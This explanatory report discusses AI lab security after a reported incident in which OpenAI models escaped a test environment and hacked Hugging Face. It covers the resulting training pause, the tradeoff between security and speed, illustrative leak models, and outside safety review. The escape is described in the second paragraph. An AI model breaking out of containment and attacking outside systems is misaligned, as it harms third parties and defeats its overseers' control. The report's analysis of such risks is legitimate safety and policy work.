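Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems, according to two people cited in the November Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. As part of the overhaul, which also restricts access to sensitive work, he reassigned a quarter of the production engineers in August. No source has reported a larger commitment of staff time to a lab's security. The figure of a quarter comes from one unnamed person, and nobody has published the number of engineers.

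The timing suggests that the company's main worry was its own AI models. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted some training in response and announced stricter isolation and monitoring of its models. OpenAI expected the new measures to add about 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the main document setting out its safety rules.

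OpenAI designed the sealed test environment and better logs to contain software. They may also block some staff shortcuts, but they would hardly affect an engineer who keeps notes in a personal account.

### Can a lab afford to slow down?

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition makes serious security impossible for the people who run AI companies. "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure," he wrote on X, even against the country's greatest adversaries. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives a supporting example. Two employees warned executives about weak security around OpenAI's models months before the models escaped, and the executives answered that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates.

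OpenAI's pause is evidence against the strongest version of DePue's claim, because the company stopped part of its training and accepted a permanent 20 percent increase in computing costs for the affected parts. If those parts make up half of all its training, the total rises by 10 percent, and a fixed supply of chips would do about 9 percent less training. But OpenAI did this only after a public disaster, and a quiet leak of research methods might never create the same pressure.

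Leopold Aschenbrenner had made much of the same diagnosis two years before DePue, but called the problem a tragedy of the commons. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt a single lab, but that the United States would gain if every lab accepted it. In his view, slower progress that stays secret is worth more than full-speed progress that a rival steals at once.

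In a simple model with invented numbers, two American labs each make 100 units of progress a year, or 90 with strict controls. A foreign rival makes 60 units by itself and also gets whatever either lab leaks. If neither lab adopts the controls and everything leaks, the rival reaches 100 and the American lead is zero. If only one lab adopts them, it falls 10 units behind the other lab, and the rival still reaches 100 from the other lab's leaks. If both adopt them and nothing leaks, the American lead is 90 − 60, or 30 units.

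The result depends heavily on how much information leaks. Without controls or leaks, the lead would be 40 units. If leaks let the rival close a quarter of that gap, the lead is 30, the same as with perfect controls. Below a quarter, the slowdown reduces the lead more than the leaks do. If the controls stop only half of the leakage, they are worth having only when leaks would otherwise close more than 40 percent of the gap. Aschenbrenner assumed that everything would leak. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real share, which matters more to the argument than whether the slowdown is 5 or 15 percent.

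Google DeepMind writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field applies them. For models that help with cyberattacks, it judges that levels above 2+ are probably not worth the "costs to innovation". It also allows itself to accept less than the recommended level if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. This exception is reasonable for one lab, because protecting its models better than its rivals do achieves little if a thief can steal an equivalent elsewhere. But if every lab used the exception, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others.

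Aschenbrenner had two more replies to people who worried about friction. First, he thought only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, even if many more needed the general idea, so strict controls need not affect most staff. Second, he expected the government to impose harsh security eventually, and thought labs would suffer less if they tightened gradually than all at once. OpenAI's experience with tenting somewhat supports the second reply, since the company needed time to find a version that staff could work with.

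His example of the trading firms shows that a fast, profitable company can keep secrets, but is weaker evidence that labs could easily copy them. Trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, whereas California law makes it easy for researchers to move straight to a rival. Many AI researchers also come from universities, where people build careers by sharing results.

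### When secrecy costs more than it saves

Some methods lose their value too quickly to justify the delay that tenting causes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some give a lab an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Suppose tenting delays the use of a new method across the lab by three weeks, while without tenting there is a 20 percent chance that the method leaks immediately. If rivals would discover the method independently in eight weeks, tenting leaves five weeks of full advantage, compared with an average of 6.4 weeks without it. If they would need two years, tenting leaves 101 weeks, compared with about 83. With these invented figures, the lab should tent the method that rivals would need two years to discover and let its staff share the other freely within the lab.

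Restrictions also take away some benefits of collaboration that are hard to measure. A researcher on one restricted project may spend a month on a problem that someone on another has already solved, without either of them finding out. Labs can track logins and waiting times, but they can't count the conversations that restrictions prevent. Estimates of what labs lose through secrecy are therefore likely to be too low, as are counts of leaks.

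Outside safety review is the hardest case for these controls. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) connects OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers with questions about independent testing. Staff who fear for their jobs may tell an auditor too little. RAND's level 4 would add requirements that staff report relationships and have their publications reviewed, which could further discourage informal contact.

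A lab can protect its secrets and still allow review. It can admit auditors to a project in the same way as employees, show them documents on its own machines and tell staff in writing what they may discuss. RAND's level 2 already includes protection for whistleblowers. An approved way to report dangers is especially important, because a researcher without one may use an unapproved one for reasons that many people would respect.

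The public may also benefit when some methods spread. The RAND team takes no position on which methods a lab should keep secret, but notes that a technique for better medical reasoning is very different from one that makes weapons easier to build.

### Displacement that nobody has counted

No frontier lab appears to have published evidence on whether its controls move work to unapproved channels. Anthropic has not reported whether its approved list of programs led people to use more web tools or personal phones, and OpenAI has not reported where conversations went when it introduced tenting. Google DeepMind discusses how controls can hamper innovation but gives no figures. Without such data, outsiders can't apply the break-even rule for displacement to any real control at a lab.

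Anthropic came closest in May 2025, when its listed next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of how quickly it resolved exceptions. It did not say how many there were or whether the bypasses were approved, accidental or deliberate. A count would be useful but easy to misread. An employee who asks for an exception is still using the official route, so a fall in requests could mean that the controls have become easier to follow or that people have stopped asking.
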